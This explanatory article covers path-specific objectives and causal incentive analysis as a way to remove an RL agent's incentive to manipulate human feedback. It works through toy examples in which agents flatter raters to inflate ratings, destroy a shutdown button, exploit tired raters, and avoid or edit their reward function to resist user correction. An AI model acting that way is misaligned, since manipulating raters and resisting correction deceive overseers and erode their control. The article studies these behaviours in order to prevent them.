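# Can changing an AI agent's objective remove its incentive to manipulate human feedback?

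## Feedback, objectives and incentives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, such as giving a helpful answer or a fair summary, but people can judge which of two attempts is better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in training large language models.

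Training on human feedback has an inherent weakness, because people have to see behaviour before they can judge it, and seeing it can change them. An agent (any system whose training adjusts its actions to earn reward) can therefore get a better judgement by flattering the judge or stirring up the judge's emotions, as well as by doing better work. One proposed remedy changes the quantity that training maximises, so that gains made by influencing the judge no longer count. To assess this remedy, readers need to know how the training works, where it can be changed, and what it means for an agent to have an incentive.

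### How training on ratings works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict the next word of internet text and train it on example questions and answers until it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Second, they collect ratings, typically by showing a rater (a person or a model standing in for one) two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern,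 took roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then the predicted chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 > y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

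Developers choose the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. This procedure doesn't record why a rater made a choice. If raters tend to prefer correct answers and answers that compliment them, correctness and compliments both raise the score.

The reinforcement learning step then maximises the expected score minus a penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the model can drift to raise its score, but it is the same for a given amount of drift whether the higher score comes from better work or from flattery.

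In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions in sequence, each changing the situation it faces next, and the algorithm credits early actions with rewards that arrive later. In RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is usually one prompt and one answer. The answer does not determine the next prompt, and the reward covers the answer as a whole. Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer episode.

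Commercial developers add more reward signals to the same loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, and OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

### Where a fix can act

A developer who finds that a model flatters its raters can change the data, for example by discarding comparisons that a response won through flattery or by hiring more careful raters. The developer can also correct the reward model, for example by subtracting points for flattery while leaving the ratings alone. A third option is to change the objective, which is the quantity that the learning algorithm maximises. The objective determines which effects of an action count and how far ahead the algorithm credits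 reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes path-specific objectives, which exclude any effect that an action has through something like a person's beliefs.

These borders are softer than they look. Take a developer who deletes every output with a negative reward and trains the model to imitate the rest. That looks like a change to the data and nothing else. But as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) sets out, the resulting training maximises

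$$\sum_{\tau \in T^+} \mu(\tau)\, R(\tau) \log \pi(\tau),$$

where $T^+$ is the set of outputs with positive reward, $\mu(\tau)$ is how often output $\tau$ occurs in the data, $R(\tau)$ is its reward and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The deleted outputs carry zero weight, so training no longer pushes the model away from them directly. The filter has written a new objective.

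Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to the recipe above, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It has no separate reward model to correct, so a developer has to change the pairs or the formula used to train on them.

The distinction between reward model and objective causes the most trouble for this question. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. Posts can shift the user's opinions, and a user with stronger emotions may click more predictably. The paper's redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, whatever the user actually does afterwards. The paper correctly calls this a change to the objective, since the user's altered opinions no longer affect the reward.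 But an engineer makes this change by replacing actual clicks with a learned model as the source of reward, so the result depends on what the model learned. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked before earlier posts changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

The same caution applies to a reward model fitted to human ratings. While a language model trains against a fixed reward model, no rater reads its answers, so its answers can't make a rater more lenient. But if flattery made raters more lenient when they supplied the original comparisons, the reward model has learned to score flattering answers highly, and training still rewards the language model for flattery.

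### A graph of the feedback channel

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to specify which routes to reward an agent has. A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node: squares for the agent's decisions, circles for other facts about the world, and diamonds for the reward (technically, utility). An arrow into a decision marks what the agent can observe when it decides. Any other arrow means that the node it starts from can causally affect the node it points to. The arrows never form a loop.

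The smallest diagram that captures training on ratings has four nodes and two routes:

```
action → work quality  → reward
action → rater's state → reward
```

The feedback channel is the causal route from the agent's action, through the rater's beliefs, mood or preferences, to the reward the agent receives. The developer wants the agent to earn its reward by a different route. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain both links in the channel in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. A person must observe behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can affect the person, and the person's state can affect the feedback. They add that the problem is worse in long interactions but exists even when the agent acts only once. Limiting each episode to a single answer therefore does not remove the channel, because that answer can flatter the rater before they rate it.

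Suppose an agent gives a report to a rater who scores it immediately, with no reward model in between. The agent can write a plain report or a flattering one. The flattering report is slightly worse because some of the effort went into the flattery, but it makes the rater more lenient. The rating is the sum of the report's quality and the rater's leniency.

| Report | Work quality | Rater's leniency | Rating |
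|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 5 | 9 |

An agent that maximises the rating chooses the flattering report, which is rated 9, over the plain one, which is rated 6. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. Here the intended reward is quality alone, which is 6 for the plain report and 4 for the flattering one. If the ratings served as Bradley-Terry scores, the gap of 3 points would mean that raters pick the flattering report about 95% of the time, so a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would also score it higher.

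### Control incentives and the graphical test

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score differently by setting that variable through its action. (The full name is instrumental control incentive, because control of the variable is a means to reward.) Everitt and colleagues define it with a counterfactual. Write $U$ for the total reward and $X$ for the variable in question. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward the agent would get if everything went as it does under its actual policy, except that $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$. There is a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

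$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes.

In the example, the optimal policy is to flatter, and the reward $U$ is 9. If quality stays at 4 but leniency takes its plain-report value of 0, the reward falls to 4, so the agent has a control incentive over leniency. If leniency stays at 5 but quality takes its plain-report value of 6, the reward rises to 11, so the agent also has a control incentive over quality. Neither available report earns 4 or 11. The calculation changes one variable at a time, which no real action could do, to test whether the choice of report affects the reward through each variable.

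Under this definition, an agent can have a control incentive even when its best action does not exploit the rater. Suppose flattery raised leniency by only 1 point. The flattering report would earn 5 and the plain one 6, so an optimal agent would write plainly. It would still have a control incentive over leniency, because quality 6 with leniency 1 would earn 7. In this example, flattery becomes the better choice only when it raises leniency by more than 2 points, the amount by which it lowers quality.

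Often nobody knows the numbers, but the graph is enough to tell whether a control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the action through $X$ to the reward. "Admits" means that at least one choice of numbers produces the incentive. If no path leads from the action to $X$, the agent can't change $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to the reward, changing $X$ doesn't affect the reward. In either case the two sides of the inequality are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, they show how to construct numbers that produce the incentive for any graph that has the path.

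So we can use the graph to prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Everitt and colleagues make this point in the reward-tampering paper, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and there may be no actual dependence. For example, the same four-node diagram also fits a rater who is unaffected by flattery. Leniency is then 0 in both rows of the table, and the agent has no control incentive over it.

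A designer can rule out an incentive to influence the rater by breaking every path in the causal diagram that runs through the rater's state. This result holds whatever the exact probabilities and rewards, and however capable the agent becomes. But a designer who leaves out an arrow is assuming that there is no influence at all, however slight or indirect, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. Everitt and colleagues accept that the causal structure must be known, but reply that much of it follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That reply seems stronger for the arrows into the reward, which designers choose, than for the arrows into a person's mood. Their theorem also covers only a single decision, so longer interactions must first be converted into that form, for example by fixing in advance how the agent will act later.

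### Incentive, influence and disposition

A control incentive is a property of an objective and the environment in which an agent pursues it. Knowing whether one exists is not enough to establish what happens to people or what a trained model has learned.

An agent can change people without having an incentive to. The definition of a control incentive ignores side effects, so every optimal policy might push a variable the same way even though that variable has no bearing on reward. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the difference between intended effects and side effects with a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to get the money, since he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He would still have started it if the car was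 going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under their own proposal, an agent with no control incentive over a person's beliefs may still affect them systematically while doing something else.

A trained agent's disposition, meaning what it has learned to do, can differ from its training objective even when that objective is exactly what its designers meant. The standard demonstration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. The coin normally sits at the far right of the level. Agents trained on such levels were rewarded for collecting the coin, but they learned to run to the right-hand end and ignored the coin when researchers put it somewhere else. Agents trained on levels with the coin in varied places did learn to go after it. Because training can produce such mismatches,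 Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis of reward tampering to the training objective.

An agent's behavior doesn't always match its incentives. An agent may have an incentive to flatter but never learn to, because it never happens to try flattery in training or lacks the skill to benefit from it. Ward and colleagues leave open whether current content recommenders are manipulative, even though the graph gives them a path through the user's preferences. A model that learned to flatter under one objective may also keep doing so for a while after its developers switch to another.

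Telling these cases apart takes an experiment on the trained model. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the report example, the experimenter would fix the rater's leniency at 5 whatever the agent writes, so the plain report would earn 11 and the flattering one 9. An agent that flattered to gain leniency should then switch to plain reports, while one that flatters out of habit will keep flattering.

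## The formal case for ignoring effects through the rater

An agent's work will always affect the person who rates it, but a developer can choose whether that effect earns reward. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) gave an early formula for excluding that effect from the reward. The post, published on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, credits the idea to Chris Olah. Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to agents that act over many steps and called the result a path-specific objective.

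### Holding a channel fixed

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $C$ the outcome that determines its utility, and $B$ something else that the action can change. In Taylor's example, $B$ is the source code of the program that calculates the agent's reward, but it could equally be a rater's mood. Let $d$ and $d'$ be probability distributions over actions, and let $do(A)$ mean that something sets $A$ from outside. Taylor scores the alternative behaviour $d'$ against the actual behaviour $d$ as

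$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

The actual behaviour determines $B$. The alternative then determines the outcome, with $B$ fixed at that value. Behaviour $d$ is optimal if, when $d$ is the actual behaviour, no alternative scores higher than $d$.

Taylor illustrates the rule with a paperclip-making agent that has a shutdown button. The agent's utility depends on whether the button ends up pressed:

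| Action | Button afterwards | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor's rule, that action is never best. With the button held unpressed, making 10 paperclips beats destroying the button and making 9. With the button held pressed, shutting down scores 10 and destroying the button scores 0.

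But no single action is optimal either. If the agent shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and it would have scored higher by making paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button ends up pressed, and it would have scored higher by shutting down. Taylor shows that the only optimal behaviour is to choose between these two actions at random. The values in the table imply a 50% chance of each, which gives both a score of 5 in the agent's calculation. The rule therefore removes the agent's reason to destroy the button, but also everything the agent could have earned. Both actions actually earn 0, because the agent either makes no paperclips while the button is unpressed or makes them and ends up with a pressed button.

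The trouble arises because the agent's own behaviour determines the reference point at which the rule holds $B$, so the reference point moves whenever that behaviour changes. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to the post, instead treats $B$ as independent of the agent's action, which requires a separate assumption about which actions $B$ responds to.

A comment under Taylor's post raised another problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the button ends up pressed, and the agent sees the result before it makes either a paperclip or a staple. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, staples only if it isn't, and paperclips are worth slightly more. A sensible agent would use the coin to choose. Taylor's rule makes it produce paperclips every time, because the rule draws $B$ afresh and ignores the coin. An agent built this way can't respond to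 evidence about the channel, even evidence it did nothing to produce.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They hold that an agent ought not to use such parts. Their main example is a person's political beliefs, and a rater's beliefs, mood and preferences fit the definition just as well.

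They give five reasons why a state can be hard to reward. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with users' political views. A ranking may exist, but the designers can't be trusted to describe it. The reward may be unenforceable. If the state is the machinery that calculates the reward, an agent that has altered the machinery may never receive the penalty. The law may forbid the reward, for instance where the state is an asset's market price and deliberately moving it would be market manipulation. Finally, the designers may want to keep roles separate, as when a judge has to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

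It is hard to design a reward for an agent's effect on a rater's mood, for more than one of these reasons. Few developers would want to specify which opinions their raters should hold. Raters also help produce the reward, and a rater who has been won over by flattery won't give it a low score.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function doesn't solve the problem. The click-rewarded recommender can gain by changing users' preferences even though its reward function has no term for them. Adding a term for people's welfare may not solve it either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a correctly specified welfare goal has a reason not to destroy the people who can overrule it, but can still gain by making them less likely to use that power, since this need not harm anyone. Clark's argument is theoretical and assumes an agent that treats its goal as settled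 and sees no value in correction. Under those assumptions, specifying raters' welfare more accurately doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate their feedback.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world at each step into a delicate part $Z_t$ and everything else, $S_t$, which they call robust. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$. The agent then scores a candidate action $a$ by the return it would get if it took $a$ while the delicate state took the values it would have had under $\bar a$:

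$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the sequence of delicate states that would have followed the default action, and $\epsilon$ stands for all chance events.

In the report example, the delicate state is the rater's leniency, and the plain report is a natural default. A rater who reads the plain report has leniency 0, so the objective uses 0 for both reports:

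| Report | Work quality | Actual leniency | Rating | Leniency under the default | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The flattering report now scores 4 and the plain report scores 6, so the agent writes the plain one. The rater would still give the flattering report a 9, but the 5 points that came through the rater's leniency no longer count.

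Strictly, a path-specific effect is a difference from the default, a definition that comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal effects. It is $4 - 6 = -2$ for the flattering report and 0 for the plain report. Adding the default's return of 6 gives the scores in the table. Farquhar and colleagues drop this constant because it is the same for every action and so can't change which one is best.

The definition avoids both problems with Taylor's rule. The designer chooses the default, so the reference point doesn't change when the agent's behaviour does. The imagined default also has the same chance events $\epsilon$ as the real case. If a coin came up heads in reality, it also comes up heads in the imagined default, so the agent can act on what it saw.

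The path-specific objective doesn't require the agent to leave the rater unchanged. Suppose the agent could also write an exhaustive report with quality 7, but so tedious that leniency falls to −3. The rating would be 4, but the path-specific score would be 7, so the agent would write the report and annoy the rater. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their objective from methods that penalise an agent for changing parts of the world. Their objective gives the agent no reason to change or protect the delicate state. It therefore produces safe behaviour only if that state is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm.

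### Why no control incentive remains

The proof first removes the paths that create the incentive, then shows that an agent trained on the new objective behaves as if those paths did not exist.

In the full causal influence diagram, an action affects both the robust and the delicate state at the next step. Each state can affect the other a step later, and both can affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow into the delicate state that comes from an action or from the robust state, starting at the moment of decision. Deleting only the arrows from actions would leave indirect routes. For example, an agent could put a glowing self-assessment in the project file, which is part of the robust state, and the rater might read it a week later. After both deletions, the delicate state depends only on its own past and on chance.

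The trimmed graph has no path from the action to the delicate state, so by Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion, the agent can have no control incentive over that state.

The agent acts in the real world, where the deleted arrows still exist, so the rest of the proof connects the trimmed graph to that world. Pearl's definition calculates a path-specific effect by changing the inputs to each variable. A variable receives the value that follows from the candidate action along each remaining arrow, and the value that would have followed from the default action along each deleted one. Since the trimming removes every route from the action into the delicate state, that state takes its default values. Maximising the path-specific objective in the real world is therefore the same problem as maximising ordinary return in a model with the trimmed graph, so that graph shows the agent's incentives.

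Under the new objective, the best action is the plain report, which scores 6. Setting leniency to the value that flattery would produce in the trimmed model doesn't change that score, because flattery has no effect on leniency there. Both sides of the definition equal 6, which confirms that the control incentive is gone.

For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues apply the proof to each decision in turn, assuming that the agent's later actions come from the policy it expects to follow. *MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical criterion to a different objective, which credits each action only with its immediate reward. It proves that the agent then has no control incentive over later states and rewards, but still has one over the immediate state and the approval its action receives.

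The proof does not rule out two other kinds of incentive. One is the intervention incentive, an older notion that *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes from control incentives. It exists whenever an agent would gain from being able to set a variable directly. A chess program has an intervention incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. The path-specific objective keeps the arrow from leniency to reward, so the agent would still score more if the assumed leniency were higher. The rater is protected because no action can raise that assumed leniency.

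Carey and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy must take account of a variable. An agent with a path-specific objective can have a response incentive for the delicate state, so it may adapt to a rater's mood without any incentive to change it.

### An agent that won't push but will adapt

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this combination in a toy world. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river, and the person's position is the delicate state. The agent can take the long path, try the short path, or push the person into the river.

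| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. To measure the harm, the researchers use an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the standard agent $10 - 11 = -1$. Designers could solve the problem in a world this simple by adding the penalty to the reward, but the oracle represents a judgement that nobody would know how to write down for a truly delicate state.

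The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. In that calculation, barging doesn't clear the way, so the short path is worth 0. The agent takes the long path and gets a return of 1 on both the ordinary and the oracle measure. Its ordinary return is a tenth of the standard agent's. Farquhar and colleagues regard this lower return as the intended result, because they assume the reward function omits something that matters.

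The next version of the agent has a 0.1 chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. At its next decision, the agent treats the person being in the river as the current state and uses the short path for a reward of 10. Its average return is 1.43, and its oracle return is 0.9. Each push adds 11 points to the difference between the two returns, so the average difference of 0.53 means that the agent knocks the person in on roughly one run in twenty. An agent that refused to use the short path after an accident would push the person in just as often and score lower on the oracle measure.

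This flexibility is less attractive when the delicate state belongs to a rater. Suppose raters who are tired at the end of a shift stop checking references. A path-specific agent has no incentive to tire them out. But if they are already tired, the objective uses the reward a tired rater would give, so the agent can save effort by leaving out references without losing reward. Removing the control incentive stops the agent from deliberately weakening supervision, but the agent can still exploit supervision that is weak for other reasons.

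### Estimating the default state

To train an agent this way, a designer needs an estimate of the delicate state under the default, written $\bar z$. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

| Method | Estimate of the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The state that would follow from a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ | A good enough simulation of the whole system |
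| State baseline | The state that a chosen rule predicts from the current one | Knowledge of how the state tends to change naturally |
| Fixed state | The current state, held constant | A measurement of the state, and little expected change |

Suppose a rater reads reports all afternoon and gets steadily less lenient. A policy baseline would simulate the same rater reading plain reports all afternoon. A state baseline would lower leniency by a set amount after each report. A fixed state would measure leniency at the start and assume it never changes. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled method and treat the other two as heuristics for when a full simulation isn't possible. They also show that several earlier designs, including agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function, amount to particular choices of $\bar z$.

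Whichever method the designer picks, $\bar z$ must not depend on anything that the agent's action can affect. The arrow from the delicate state to the reward is still in place, so if the action can change the estimate, a path runs from the action through the estimate to the reward, and the incentive returns. For example, if the designer estimated default leniency by surveying raters *after* they had read the agent's report, flattery would raise the survey result, which would raise the score.

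A subtler version of the mistake arises over several steps. In the barging world, the fixed-state method uses the person's current position, which the agent updates at each new decision but must hold fixed while evaluating that decision. If a programmer instead updated the position after every step and let an ordinary learning algorithm add up the rewards, the agent would learn to barge. Barging would earn 0, and the short path would then earn 10 with the person now recorded as in the river. The method therefore needs a separate imagined future for each action as well as a new reward formula.

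Farquhar and colleagues add that the estimate should not depend on the agent's current policy, because if it did, the standard proofs that learning algorithms converge would no longer apply. The shutdown-button game shows what can go wrong when the reference point changes with the agent's behaviour.

The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive. Suppose the designer wrongly assumed that the person was in the river all along. The agent would see no point in barging, so it wouldn't deliberately push the person, but it would keep trying the short path and failing. A bad estimate of the default therefore makes the agent worse at its job, but doesn't make it manipulative unless the agent can influence the estimate.

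The designer does, however, need an accurate estimate of the reward the action *would* earn with the delicate state at $\bar z$. In the report example, the rater gives a 9, and the designer has to recover the 4. Suppose the designer fits a model that predicts ratings from a report's wording and a crude measure of the rater's mood. If the measure misses some of the effect of flattery, the model will attribute that effect to the wording, and flattering reports will score above 4. The agent would then still have a reason to flatter, even though the theorem holds for the variable labelled "leniency".

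This makes the choice of variables as important as the proof. Taylor expected the ignored channel to be difficult to define precisely in any practical application. Farquhar and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to divide real situations into the nodes of a graph, that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

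### What experiments can identify

A designer without a simulator might try to measure path-specific effects by experiment. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this is possible. It defines an effect as experimentally identifiable if the results of all possible controlled experiments would determine its value.

The report example passes this test. Write $L$ for leniency and $R$ for the rating. The path-specific score of the flattering report is

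$$\sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(\text{flattering},\, L=\ell)]\; P(L=\ell \mid do(\text{plain})).$$

One experiment shows how lenient raters are after a plain report. Another shows how they rate the flattering report when the experimenter holds their leniency at that level. Combining the two results gives 4. Holding a person's leniency fixed while they read flattery would be hard in practice, but it is logically possible.

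A problem arises when a variable the action changes affects the outcome along both a path that counts and a path that doesn't. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to take one value for the first path and another for the second. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors prescribe for it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as they would have without AZT. The calculation needs each patient's pneumonia status with the drug for the direct path and without the drug for the path through antibiotics, and no trial can observe both in one patient.

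They prove that when a recanting witness exists, experiments can't identify the path-specific effect. When none exists, and no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, experiments can. (The preprint by Farquhar and colleagues states the condition backwards, saying that an effect is unidentifiable when there is *no* such variable, but the example it gives is a correct one.)

Over several time steps, the robust state is usually a recanting witness. It affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the path-specific effects their objective needs.

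The proof by Avin and colleagues rests on a pair of models that agree on every experiment and disagree on the answer. Their numbers carry over to a rater who tests software. An agent can submit a default program or a new one. A program either runs or crashes on the rater's computer, and a crash annoys the rater. A calm rater gives 1 to a program that runs and 0 to one that crashes, while an annoyed rater gives 0 to everything. The raters have three types of computer in equal numbers, and nobody can tell the types apart:

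| Computer | Case 1: default | Case 1: new | Case 2: default | Case 2: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Runs | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
| Type B | Crashes | Runs | Crashes | Runs |
| Type C | Crashes | Runs | Runs | Runs |

In both cases the default runs on a third of the computers and the new program runs on two thirds, so trials of the two programs would give the same results in either case. The path-specific score of the new program is the share of computers on which it runs and on which the rater would have been calm after the default. In case 1 there are no such computers, so the score is 0. In case 2 the type C computers meet both conditions, so the score is 1/3. The default scores 1/3 in both cases. The agent should therefore avoid the new program in case 1 and be indifferent in case 2, but no experiment on these raters could show which case it is in.

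The example also shows a drawback of the objective. The new program is better because it runs on twice as many computers, but the path-specific score never ranks it above the default. It gets no credit for running on a computer where the default would have crashed, because the score is calculated as if the rater there were annoyed.

This difficulty can arise even with a single answer. The report example worked because quality had no effect on leniency. If good work also puts raters in a good mood, quality lies on both paths. This is harmless when the text of an answer fully determines its quality, because the designer can look up the quality of both answers. It is a problem when chance also affects quality, as with programs that crash on some computers.

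Several assumptions can fill the gap. Avin and colleagues note that in linear models a recanting witness need not prevent identification. The same is true if the rating is quality plus leniency, because the designer can then average the two separately without knowing how they are related within individual raters. Weaker assumptions can sometimes bound the answer. In the software example, the trials alone show that the score lies between 0 and 1/3. Assuming that the two programs crash independently would give $2/3 \times 1/3 = 2/9$, but the trials provide no evidence for that assumption.

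Another approach is to change the question to one that a trial can answer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids outcomes from two incompatible worlds and makes questions about causal pathways testable in future randomised trials. In such a trial, researchers could delete the compliments from the flattering report, leave the rest of the text unchanged and collect new ratings. If the compliments affect only leniency and the remaining text affects only quality, the new ratings will average 4. The paper proves that the two approaches remain closely linked except where there is a recanting witness, so the new one doesn't recover the missing quantity in the multi-step cases.

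A simulator removes the problem because it can replay the same chance events. The developer runs the default action, records the delicate state, resets the simulator with the same random numbers, and runs the candidate action with the recorded state in place. When the rater is a language model, the developer can do much of this directly by running copies of the rater on both answers. With human raters, the developer first needs a model of how people's moods and beliefs respond to what they read, and experiments on people can't fully check the part of that model the objective relies on.

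## Proofs for agents that learn their reward function from people

Developers often keep collecting feedback while an agent works and use it to correct the agent's reward function. This gives the agent another way to gain from influencing people. Some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, so the agent can score higher by steering its users towards an easy one, or by avoiding users who would give it a hard one. Developers can't solve this by preventing users from changing the reward function, because users' corrections are supposed to change what the agent does.

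### A gridworld with an editable reward function

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a gridworld, a simple grid that an agent moves around one tile at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each time step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The reward function consists of two parameters, $\Theta$, each either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks instead.

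One tile represents the user. When the agent steps on it, both parameters change to their intended values, as if the user had noticed and corrected a mistake. Each parameter also has a tile that flips the parameter's sign when the agent steps on it. The designers expect the correction to work as long as the agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the parameter tiles. Tampering means influencing the reward function by breaking conditions like these. With human raters, avoiding the user would correspond to hiding work from them, and flipping a parameter could correspond to persuading them to want something else.

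A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the rewards it will receive under whatever reward function is in force at the time. In this world, an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, although the intended reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues' first claim is that a standard agent *may* have a control incentive to tamper. It would have none if, for example, the reward function already gave every state the maximum reward.

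### Judging the future by the current reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the states that a plan will lead to and scores them with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the quantity it maximises changes from

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

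where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $m$ is the last step. The agent already has $\Theta_k$ when it chooses its action, so it can't change it. (This is a path-specific objective with the reward function as the delicate state.)

The formula does not specify what the agent expects to do after a correction. Everitt and colleagues consider two possibilities, which lead to opposite behaviour towards the user.

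A change-aware agent predicts that it will pursue a new reward function once it has one. After meeting the user, it would stop collecting rocks and might push them back out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. That outcome is bad by its current reward function, so it avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions discussed below, the only control incentive such an agent can have over its reward function is to preserve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already shown, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that an agent of this kind won't rewrite its own goals.

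This design prevents tampering, but it also makes the agent resist correction. The general reason, as Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is that almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements the idea as a filter on the agent's experiences. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience, and scores the two resulting policies using its current estimate of return. It learns from the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. If the estimate is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the filter rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and accepts every experience that would raise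 it by more than $2\epsilon$.

The experiment tested the filter in a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that makes each rock appear to earn +10 instead of −1. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the filtered agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the filtered agent had first trained in a version without the switch, where it learned to value diamonds. If that early training had taught it to value rocks, the filter could have screened out a genuine correction from the user.

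The other design is a change-blind agent. At every step it plans as if it will control all its future actions and never see a new reward function. When the function does change, the agent makes a new plan. In the gridworld it neither avoids the user nor alters the parameters, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues prove, using only two of the three assumptions, that it has no control incentive over the reward function.

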